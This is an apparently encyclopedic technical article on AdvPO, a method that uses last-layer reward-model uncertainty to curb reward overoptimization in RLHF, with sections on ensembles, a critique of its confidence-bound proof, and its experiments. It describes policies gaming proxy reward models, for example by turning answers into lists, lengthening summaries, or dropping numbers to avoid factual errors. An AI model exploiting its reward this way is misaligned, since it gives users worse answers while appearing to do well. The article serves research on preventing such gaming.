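# AdvPO: using reward-model uncertainty to limit overoptimization in RLHF

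## Reward models, overoptimization and the cost of ensembles

AdvPO (Adversarial Policy Optimization) is a method for limiting overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to fit human preferences. In RLHF, the language model learns to produce answers that score well with a second model, which imitates human judgement. Overoptimization occurs when, after enough training, the language model produces bad answers that score well. AdvPO estimates how large the scoring errors could be and trains the language model against the worst errors that the estimate allows. Xiaoying Zhang, Jean-François Ton, Wei Shen, Hongning Wang and Yang Liu, a group based largely at ByteDance Research, presented the method at NeurIPS 2024 in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. An earlier version circulated as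 *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model pretrained to continue text from a very large corpus. Engineers first train it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model, π_SFT, assigns a probability π_SFT(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

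The second step turns human judgement into a number. People see a prompt with two responses and pick one, which gives a dataset D of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. A reward model learns from these choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality r\*(x,y). If q_c and q_r are the hidden qualities of the chosen and the rejected response, the probability of a person preferring y_c is

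P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = e^(q_c) / (e^(q_c) + e^(q_r)) = σ(q_c − q_r),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses of equal quality give 50%. A quality gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes r\*, so training looks for a function r that makes the recorded choices likely. It minimizes the loss

L(r) = −E_D[ log σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ) ],

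in which E_D means the average over the dataset. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.31 to the average; if it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, the pair adds 1.31. Only the gap enters the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, which is harmless for one reward model and a nuisance for anyone who wants to compare the scores of several.

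Engineers usually build the reward model from the SFT model by replacing the layer that predicts words with a layer that outputs a single number. Everything beneath that layer computes a vector e(x,y), the last-layer embedding, with d entries. The new layer, or reward head, is another list of d numbers, φ, and the score is their product:

r(x,y) = φᵀe(x,y) = φ₁e₁ + φ₂e₂ + … + φ_d e_d.

If the embedding is (2, −1) and the head is (0.6, 0.1), the score is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The score is linear in the embedding, no matter how complicated the network that produced the embedding is. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate depends on this linearity.

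In the third step a copy of the SFT model, now called the policy and written π, generates responses and receives the reward model's scores. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and keeps each update small. The goal is

max over π of E_{x∼D, y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_SFT), which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] over responses drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the policy and the SFT model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the SFT model. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

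### Overoptimization

The reward model is trained on a finite set of comparisons, mostly between ordinary responses. RLHF then pushes the policy towards whatever responses score highest, even if they are unusual. Measuring the resulting overoptimization requires true human preferences at every stage of a run, which are expensive to collect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labellers by replacing them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated this model's score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained the policy on the score of one of these models, the proxy reward. The gold model also scored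 the policy's outputs during training, but those scores weren't used to train the policy.

The proxy reward went on rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. That stretch of training, where the proxy score improves and the true one worsens, is overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

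R(d) = d(a − c · log d),

with a and c fitted to the data. Setting the derivative a − c·log d − c to zero puts the peak at log d = a/c − 1. Larger reward models had about the same a and a smaller c, so their peak came later and higher. (The formula breaks down close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) The authors attributed most of the decline to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may infer that longer is better without limit.

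An obvious weakness of the design, which Gao and colleagues pointed out, is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Researchers still use it because it makes the error visible. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

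The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which should limit overoptimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, it did little more than stop training early. For a given KL divergence, the policy reached the same gold reward with or without the penalty, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. More generally, the penalty compares the policy's probabilities with those of the SFT model and uses no information about the preference data. Two responses with the same probability ratio receive the same penalty, even if people compared hundreds of answers like one of them and none like the other. A strong penalty therefore holds the policy back from real improvements as well as spurious ones.

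Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that the KL penalty can also be weak exactly where the reward model is least reliable. If the SFT model gives a poor answer a probability of 0.002 and the policy gives it 0.001, the log ratio is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the penalty for this sample becomes a bonus of 0.69β. The average penalty over all the policy's responses cannot fall below zero, but PPO learns from individual samples, and if the reward model overrates this answer, the KL term does not offset the error.

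Setting the total KL budget according to the amount of preference data helps only in part, because the budget still doesn't account for which responses the data covered. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3.

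### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Before AdvPO, the leading remedy was to train several reward models and see where they disagreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random starting values of the reward head and the order of the examples differed. They then tried two cautious ways of combining the k scores R₁, …, R_k of a response. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest:

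R_WCO = min(R₁, …, R_k).

Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple λ of the variance:

R_UWO = R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)², where R̄ is the mean score.

If three reward models score a response at 2.0, 1.4 and 0.2, its worst-case score is 0.2. The mean is 1.2, the squared deviations are 0.64, 0.04 and 1.00, and the variance is 1.68/3 = 0.56. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.92. A second response with scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 has a mean of 1.0, a worst-case score of 0.9 and an uncertainty-weighted score just under 1.0. It ranks below the first response by the plain average but above it by both cautious rules.

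A rule like R_UWO lowers each response's reward according to that response's uncertainty, regardless of the policy's other responses. AdvPO instead considers the policy's responses together.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the gold-and-proxy design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. They first used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. With n as high as 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives the top figure as 70%). Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the plain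 mean overoptimized when labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, where the two rules only reduced it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensemble and the KL penalty therefore worked better together than either did alone.

### Errors that every model shares

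Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, differing only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. From the resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size, they built ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining but differed in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues had used the second kind, which takes less compute.

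The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new outputs, where two models with different pretraining picked a different winner from 16 candidates more than half the time. When the largest of these reward models chose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, the choices of an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the SFT model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model.

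Some exploits still worked against every ensemble. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague sentences are less likely to be wrong.

Disagreement misses such cases because it doesn't measure errors that all the models share. Each model's score can be written as Rᵢ = r\* + s + εᵢ, where s is the shared error and εᵢ is the error specific to model i. The variance across models depends only on the εᵢ, while s is added in full to the mean and the minimum. If all three models in the example above added 2 points for a list, the scores would become 4.0, 3.4 and 2.2, the variance would stay at 0.56, and both cautious rules would raise the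 response's score by the full 2 points. Models with the same training data and similar architecture are likely to share errors far from that data, where they all extrapolate in the same way.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because their setups differed. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotations for two of their three tasks. They also trained roughly to convergence at each KL weight, which leaves more time for exploits to develop. But the algebra applies in both settings, so it is safer to say that ensembles mitigate overoptimization than that they eliminate it. A later revision of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper extended this concern to AdvPO, whose worst case covers uncertainty from having a finite sample of preferences but not uncertainty about the representations that pretraining produced.

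### What ensembles cost

Every member of a full ensemble is a separate large model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. Five take 70, most of the memory on one of the 80-gigabyte processors that Zhang and colleagues used, and PPO also needs room for the policy and the SFT model. A team with fixed memory must therefore choose between several small reward models and one large one, and the results of Gao and colleagues favour large ones. Coste and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a few copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a bigger one, and that the ensemble's gains add to those from size. Their argument is fair for training, but the copies still have to run throughout policy optimization.

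Zhai and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce the memory an ensemble needs. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The members of an ensemble can then share one frozen model, with a small set of corrections for each member. For a five-member ensemble, they trained 1.25% of the parameters with Llama2-7B and 4.53% with a much smaller model.

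Members that share so much tend to agree. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the A matrices of all members and rewarded a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values. If the members are copies of one another, the stack has the same rank as a single member. Its rank rises as they become more independent, and the nuclear norm is a tractable substitute for rank. The uncertainty from an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose sharply early in training and then barely separated good outputs from overoptimized ones, while the diversified ensemble's rose gradually. A policy trained on the diversified ensemble's mean score still overoptimized, and in their summarization experiment this stopped only when they subtracted a penalty. Their penalty uses the standard deviation (√0.56 ≈ 0.75 in the example above), while Coste and colleagues used the variance.

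Evidence was mixed on how much of the network ensemble members can share. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles matched full ones in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other designs researchers have tried: reward models with several heads on one shared network, models made by averaging the weights of several others, and mixtures of specialized subnetworks, which generally made scoring slower.

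LoRA saves memory, but it does not save much computation while the policy trains. Each member's corrections change the calculation inside the network, so an ensemble of five needs five passes over every response the policy generates. The members also need extra training, and the version by Zhai and colleagues takes additional time to compute the nuclear norm. Zhang and colleagues identified the repeated passes as a potentially serious bottleneck. They wanted an uncertainty estimate that would work with a single trained reward model and add almost no computation to scoring a response.

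## Estimating reward error from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding e(x,y) and the reward head φ are learned from different data, and their estimate attributes all of the uncertainty to the head.

### Why the head and not the embedding

Pretraining on a large body of text gives the network representations that work even for tasks it never trained on. The head's weights, however, are learned only from the preference data. If the policy writes something unlike the responses in that data, the embedding should still represent it reasonably well, but the weights that turn the embedding into a score may be badly wrong.

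In support, Zhang and colleagues cite two kinds of experiment in which the embedding already contained the necessary information. In one, researchers took a network that relied on misleading cues and retrained only its last layer on a small dataset without those cues, which made the network much more robust. In the other, language models fine-tuned on noisy labels from a weaker model classified well once researchers refitted the last layer to correct labels.

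These results show that errors in the head matter, but they don't show that errors in the embedding are small. Training a reward model normally updates the whole network, so the embedding depends on the preference data too. If the network gives an empty but fluent answer almost the same embedding as a good one, no head can separate them, and an uncertainty estimate computed from the embeddings will be almost the same for both. In the comparison that *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* cites, ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little, which is some evidence against relying on that layer alone. Zhang and colleagues list their reliance on the last layer as a limitation and suggest adding intermediate layers.

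### The data matrix

The estimate comes from research on bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a reward for that option. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) used a deep network to compute features and tracked uncertainty only in the last layer, because tracking it in every weight of a large network takes too much computation. Their algorithm favours uncertain options to learn about them. AdvPO instead uses the same kind of estimate to make the policy cautious.

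The first ingredient is the data matrix, which sums over both responses in each of the N training pairs:

M_D = λI + Σᵢ [ e(xᵢ,y_c) e(xᵢ,y_c)ᵀ + e(xᵢ,y_r) e(xᵢ,y_r)ᵀ ].

Each product eeᵀ is a d-by-d table of the embedding's entries multiplied by one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀM_D v equals λ plus the sum of (vᵀe)² over all the responses. It is large if many responses have a large component along v, and close to λ if almost none do. The last-layer uncertainty of a response is then

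U(x,y) = b √( e(x,y)ᵀ M_D⁻¹ e(x,y) ),

where b sets the overall scale. Because the formula uses the inverse of M_D, a response gets a low uncertainty if its embedding points where the data was plentiful.

Suppose that embeddings have two entries, M_D = diag(100, 1), φ̂ = (1, 1) and b = 1. We would get this matrix from λ = 1 and 99 responses with the embedding (1, 0). Two new responses with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) would both score 2, but the first has an uncertainty of √(4/100) = 0.2 and the second has √(4/1) = 2. PPO with an ordinary reward model would give both the same reward.

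The calculation adds little computation to scoring a response. M_D requires one pass through the preference data and one inversion, both before policy training starts. After that, each response requires on the order of d² operations. In LLaMA-7B, from the model family used in the AdvPO experiments, d is 4,096, so d² is about 17 million, while processing one token takes about 7 billion multiplications. The stored inverse occupies roughly 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with 14 gigabytes for another 7-billion-parameter reward model.

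### Theorem 3.1

Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward network is infinitely wide, and that its neural tangent kernel (a matrix of similarities between training examples, computed from the network's gradients) is positive definite. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

|r\*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b √( e(x,y)ᵀ M_D⁻¹ e(x,y) ) + const,

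where r\* is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. The number b depends on the dataset and on δ, and a smaller δ needs a larger b.

The proof has two steps. The first establishes a confidence region for the head, a set of weights that contains the true φ\* with probability 1 − δ:

‖φ̂ − φ\*‖_{M_D} ≤ b, where ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv).

In the example above, the region is the ellipse 100(φ₁ − 1)² + (φ₂ − 1)² ≤ 1. The first weight can range from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second from 0 to 2.

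The second step carries the region over to rewards. In an infinitely wide network, training moves each weight so little that the output is almost linear in the weights. The true reward then equals e(x,y)ᵀφ\* plus a term for the difference between the ideal embedding and the learned one, and this term has an upper bound, the "const" in the theorem. For the rest, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

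|eᵀφ\* − eᵀφ̂| ≤ ‖φ\* − φ̂‖_{M_D} · √(eᵀM_D⁻¹e) ≤ b √(eᵀM_D⁻¹e).

For the response (0, 2), this allows any true score from 0 to 4, which matches the range of the second weight.

Real networks have finite width, but Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work that successfully used the same kind of approximation to study the fine-tuning of language models. Dropping the constant is harder to defend. They omit it because it is the same for every response and so cannot affect a comparison between responses, but the constant is only an upper bound on the embedding error. The error itself can be near zero for one response and near the bound for another, and the theorem does not guarantee that the bound is small. Omitting the constant therefore amounts to assuming that the embedding is reliable, which the method already took as its premise.

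### Where the proof fails

The first step has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues adapt it from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which studies outcomes such as whether a reader clicks on a news article. There, each outcome depends on one feature vector X, through an increasing function of Xᵀθ\*. Every observation therefore gives information about θ\* in the direction of X, and the right matrix is the sum of XXᵀ. Li and colleagues also require the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix to be large enough, so the data must cover every direction.

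A preference label depends on two embeddings, and only on the difference between them:

P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = σ( (e_c − e_r)ᵀφ\* ).

Whatever the two embeddings have in common cancels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, make this explicit in a paper on choosing which pairs to label. (Ton is also an author of the AdvPO paper.) Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to last-layer embeddings is logistic regression on their differences, and the information that the data holds about the head is

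Σ p(1 − p)(e_c − e_r)(e_c − e_r)ᵀ,

where p is the probability of the recorded choice. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 for a 95% favourite, so a lopsided comparison reveals less. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already proved a confidence bound for the same setting with a matrix of differences. The AdvPO paper cites their work, but M_D sums the individual embeddings.

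A small calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows what can go wrong. Take 100 copies of a pair with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let λ = 1 and b = 1. The difference is always (0, 1), so the likelihood of the labels doesn't involve the first weight at all. It could be 1 or −50 and the data would fit equally well. The two matrices are

M_D = [[201, 100], [100, 101]] and M_diff = λI + Σ(e_c − e_r)(e_c − e_r)ᵀ = diag(1, 101).

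For a response with the embedding (1, 0), M_D gives an uncertainty of √(101/10,301) ≈ 0.10, while M_diff gives 1, the same as with no data. With 10,000 copies, the uncertainty from M_D falls to about 0.01, while the uncertainty from M_diff is still 1. Under M_D, the first weight counts as well known because many responses have a large first entry, although no comparison tested that weight.

The same example breaks a specific inequality in the proof:

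‖φ̂ − φ\*‖²_{M_D} ≤ (1/κ²) ‖G(φ̂)‖²_{M_D⁻¹}.

Here κ is a lower bound on the slope of the choice probability. G(φ̂) multiplies each embedding by the difference between its choice probabilities under φ̂ and φ\*, and sums the results. If the two heads differ only in their first weight, by Δ, they give identical choice probabilities, so G(φ̂) is zero, while the left side is 201Δ². This step doesn't use the infinite-width assumption, so the example's small size does not cause the failure. The same failure occurs with any set of pairs whose members match along some direction, so it doesn't require identical copies.

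Since the theorem doesn't specify b, a large enough b could make the inequality hold. Covering an error of 1 in the first weight would take b = √201 ≈ 14.2, and the required b would grow with the square root of the number of pairs. But the same b would also raise the uncertainty along (0, 1), which the data determines well, from 0.14 to about 2, so the estimate would be valid but of little use.

How far M_D can stray follows from an identity:

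e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ = ½(e_c − e_r)(e_c − e_r)ᵀ + ½(e_c + e_r)(e_c + e_r)ᵀ.

Half of what M_D adds for each pair comes from the sum of the two embeddings, about which the label carries no information. With the same λ and b, the uncertainty computed from M_D can therefore be at most √2 times the difference-based uncertainty, but it can be smaller by any factor.

Some of the understatement is harmless. If the shared part of the embeddings depends only on the prompt, an error in its weight shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally, and the policy's best response stays the same. The understatement is harmful when paired responses share a feature that the policy can change. For example, a dataset might pair two bulleted lists for half of its prompts and two plain paragraphs for the other half. M_D assigns lists low uncertainty because they are common in the data, but the data contain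 no comparison between a list and a paragraph. A policy that turned every answer into a list would receive whatever score the head gave lists, and the estimated uncertainty would stay low. Real pairs usually differ at least slightly in most respects, so the size of the problem depends on the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure it.

Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction to the AdvPO paper, and Shen and colleagues do not present their formula as one. An earlier version of the AdvPO paper used a lemma from the neural-bandit literature for the confidence region. In bandit problems, a matrix of individual embeddings makes sense because each reward belongs to a single option.

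Without the proof, the last-layer uncertainty is better understood as a measure of how unfamiliar a response is. It is high when the response's embedding points away from those in the preference data, whether or not people's choices determined the weights in that direction. It could still be a good warning sign, since Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimization to responses unlike the training data.

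### Testing the estimate during PPO

Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate with gold and proxy reward models on two datasets. Anthropic HH has about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two alternative responses. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with two summaries. The gold models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy and policy models had 7 billion. The researchers used half of each dataset for reward modelling and the other half for PPO. They relabelled the first half by sampling each label from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, then mislabelled 30% of the pairs. The proxies reached a validation accuracy of 69% on Anthropic HH and 76% on TL;DR.

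Zhang and colleagues ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to provoke the worst overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they saved the policy's responses and computed their gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty. They did the same with two ensembles, one of three 7B reward models and one of three 3B models, whose combined size is closer to that of a single 7B model. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each uncertainty with the gap between gold and proxy reward. A value of 1 means that the uncertainty and the gap lie on a rising straight line, and −1 means a falling one.

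| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer uncertainty, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

On Anthropic HH, the last-layer estimate and the 7B ensemble performed about equally well. On TL;DR, the last-layer estimate did better, and the 3B ensemble's disagreement tended to fall as the gap widened. Adding two more 3B models did not make disagreement rise steadily with the gap, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the reward models may matter more than their number.

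Correlations this high are almost certainly between averages. Zhang and colleagues calculated them from plots of uncertainty against the gold-proxy gap, but they don't state whether each point is a single response or the mean of all the responses saved at one step. A correlation of 0.99 across individual responses would be very surprising, because the proxy gets about a quarter to a third of its validation comparisons wrong.

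Average uncertainty can track the average reward gap perfectly across training even when uncertainty ranks individual responses backwards. Suppose two responses at an early step have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3 and reward gaps of 1.2 and 0.8. Midway through training, the uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.7 and the gaps are 2.2 and 1.8. Near the end, the uncertainties are 0.9 and 1.1 and the gaps are 3.2 and 2.8. The averages are (0.2, 1), (0.6, 2) and (1.0, 3), which lie on a line, so their correlation is 1. Yet at every step the more uncertain response has the smaller gap. Penalizing individual responses for uncertainty would then push the policy in the wrong direction, because PPO learns by comparing responses generated at about the same time.

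A correlation over training steps is also fairly easy to obtain. In a run that overoptimizes, the gap grows with time, and so does anything else that drifts steadily as the policy changes. Even the step number would probably correlate well with the gap. The test still has some value, because the 3B ensemble's result on TL;DR shows that the estimate doesn't always rise. A correlation is evidence that the estimate can detect when a run is going wrong, which is weaker than evidence that it can identify the responses responsible.

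The comparison may also put the 3B ensemble at a slight disadvantage. The policy was trained against a 7B proxy, and the gap appears to be that proxy's error, so the 3B models had to predict the mistakes of a larger model from a different pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 3B models for both the policy and the proxy, keeping the same gold model. The last-layer uncertainty again rose with the gap on both datasets, though they report no correlations for this run.

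Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty about a point grows with its distance from the training points. They built it on the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen training examples. It performed about as well as the last-layer estimate on Anthropic HH. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so it would have raised a false alarm. They preferred the last-layer estimate mainly because it stayed low during those steps.

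### Evidence from RewardUQ

A broader comparison of uncertainty estimates, *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, includes a close relative of AdvPO's estimate built on differences. Its Bayesian linear head starts from a Gaussian prior over the head's weights and approximates their distribution after training by another Gaussian. The uncertainty of a response with embedding z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where

H = λI + Σ(z_c − z_r)(z_c − z_r)ᵀ.

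The full derivation also weights each pair by p(1 − p), but *RewardUQ* omits the weights so that updating the matrix takes less computation. Apart from the scale factor b, its formula differs from AdvPO's only in the matrix. The study cites AdvPO but does not test M_D, so its results don't show how much the choice of matrix matters.

It compares the Bayesian head with ensembles of small neural-network heads, LoRA ensembles, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the last layer. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on two other datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They evaluated the methods on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The base networks were either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions with up to 8 billion parameters that other developers had already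 tuned on 26 million preference pairs.

The main score rewards justified confidence. A prediction is confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If w is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and CT and CF are the shares that it ranks confidently and correctly or confidently and wrongly, the score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

If a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident and right on 50% of all pairs but confident and wrong on 5%, its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 ≈ 0.46. Doubling its confident errors to 10% would lower the score to about 0.32.

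The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but it fell behind the ensemble of small heads when the training data was UltraFeedback. Its success also depended on the underlying network. With a general Qwen3 model, both methods that kept the network frozen did worse than the two that fine-tuned it. The frozen-network methods did much better with a network already tuned for reward modelling. AdvPO partly matches this second case because it takes its embeddings from a fully trained reward model, but that model was trained on far fewer than 26 million pairs.

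*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policy, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. However, RewardBench consists of fixed responses, none of which came from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against the reward model under test. An estimate could do well on these responses and still miss the ones that overoptimization produces.

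## Training against the worst plausible reward function

The last-layer uncertainty gives every response a range of plausible scores. AdvPO finds the single reward head, within the estimated error, that gives the policy's responses the lowest average score, and trains the policy on that head's scores rather than lowering each response's reward separately.

### The max-min objective

Zhang and colleagues first write the objective as

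max over π, min over φ of E_{x∼D, y∼π}[ φᵀe(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT), with ‖φ − φ̂‖_{M_D} ≤ b.

The method is called adversarial because of its inner minimization, which finds the head in the confidence region that gives a policy the lowest average reward. The outer maximization finds the policy for which this lowest average is highest. Ideally the minimization would cover every parameter of the reward network, but that is infeasible with billions of parameters, so Zhang and colleagues fix the embedding and vary only the head. The confidence region comes from Theorem 3.1, but the proof fails for M_D, so the region may exclude the true head more often than the theorem allows.

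Zhang and colleagues call this distributionally robust optimization. The term usually means guarding against a change in the data distribution, but AdvPO keeps the prompt distribution fixed and guards against errors in the reward function. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues had already used the term this way in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for planning against the least favourable reward model in a confidence set.

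The final objective also subtracts the average reward of a set of reference responses y_ref, which can be any acceptable answers:

max over π, min over φ of E[ φᵀe(x,y) ] − E[ φᵀe(x,y_ref) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The same head scores both sets of responses. Since scores are linear in the embedding, the gap between the two averages is φᵀg, where

g = E_{x∼D, y∼π}[ e(x,y) ] − E[ e(x,y_ref) ]

is the policy's mean embedding minus the references' mean embedding. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the adversary's whole problem therefore depends on the policy through one list of 4,096 numbers.

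### Solving for the worst head

The KL term doesn't involve φ, so the inner problem is to minimize gᵀφ over an ellipsoid centred on φ̂. Zhang and colleagues solve it with a Lagrangian, which replaces the limit on φ with a price λ for exceeding it (this λ has nothing to do with the one in M_D):

L(φ, λ) = gᵀφ + (λ/2)( ‖φ − φ̂‖²_{M_D} − b² ).

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives g + λM_D(φ − φ̂) = 0, so φ = φ̂ − M_D⁻¹g/λ. Putting this back into L leaves

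gᵀφ̂ − gᵀM_D⁻¹g/(2λ) − λb²/2,

which is largest at λ\* = √(gᵀM_D⁻¹g)/b. The worst head and its value are then

φ_worst = φ̂ − M_D⁻¹g/λ\* and gᵀφ_worst = gᵀφ̂ − b√(gᵀM_D⁻¹g).

This is Theorem 4.1. The max-min problem becomes an ordinary maximization with a penalty of b√(gᵀM_D⁻¹g), the last-layer uncertainty formula applied to g instead of a single embedding. In PPO, each response receives its score under the worst head:

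r_adj(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − e(x,y)ᵀM_D⁻¹g/λ\*.

PPO treats the worst-case head φ_worst as fixed during an update, even though the head depends on the policy through g. This still gives the right gradient for the current policy, because the derivative of gᵀφ̂ − b√(gᵀM_D⁻¹g) with respect to g is φ_worst whenever g is nonzero. Training has to keep recomputing the head as the policy changes.

In the earlier example, with M_D = diag(100, 1), φ̂ = (1, 1) and b = 1, suppose the policy produces responses with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally often, and the references' mean embedding is (1, 0). The policy's mean is (1, 1), so g = (0, 1), gᵀM_D⁻¹g = 1 and λ\* = 1. The worst head is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). Both responses originally scored 2. The adjusted reward is still 2 for (2, 0) but falls to 0 for (0, 2), so PPO shifts probability towards (2, 0), which the data covers better.

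If the policy came to produce only (2, 0), g would become (1, 0), λ\* would fall to 0.1 and the worst head would be (0.9, 1). Then (2, 0) would score 1.8 and (0, 2) would score 2, so PPO would bring back some (0, 2) responses. Without a KL penalty, the two adjusted rewards are equal when about 99.5% of responses are (2, 0). A per-response penalty would give (2, 0) a reward of 1.8 and (0, 2) a reward of 0 whatever the mixture, so the policy would stop producing (0, 2).

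### One worst case for all responses

Lemma 4.2 in the AdvPO paper compares the two kinds of penalty. Let g(x,y) = e(x,y) − e(x,y_ref) for one response and its reference, and let ‖v‖ = √(vᵀM_D⁻¹v). AdvPO's penalty is b‖E[g(x,y)]‖, while the average per-response penalty is b·E[‖g(x,y)‖]. By the triangle inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so AdvPO's penalty is never larger. The per-response penalty can be larger because it uses the worst head for each response separately, even if no single head could be that bad for all of them.

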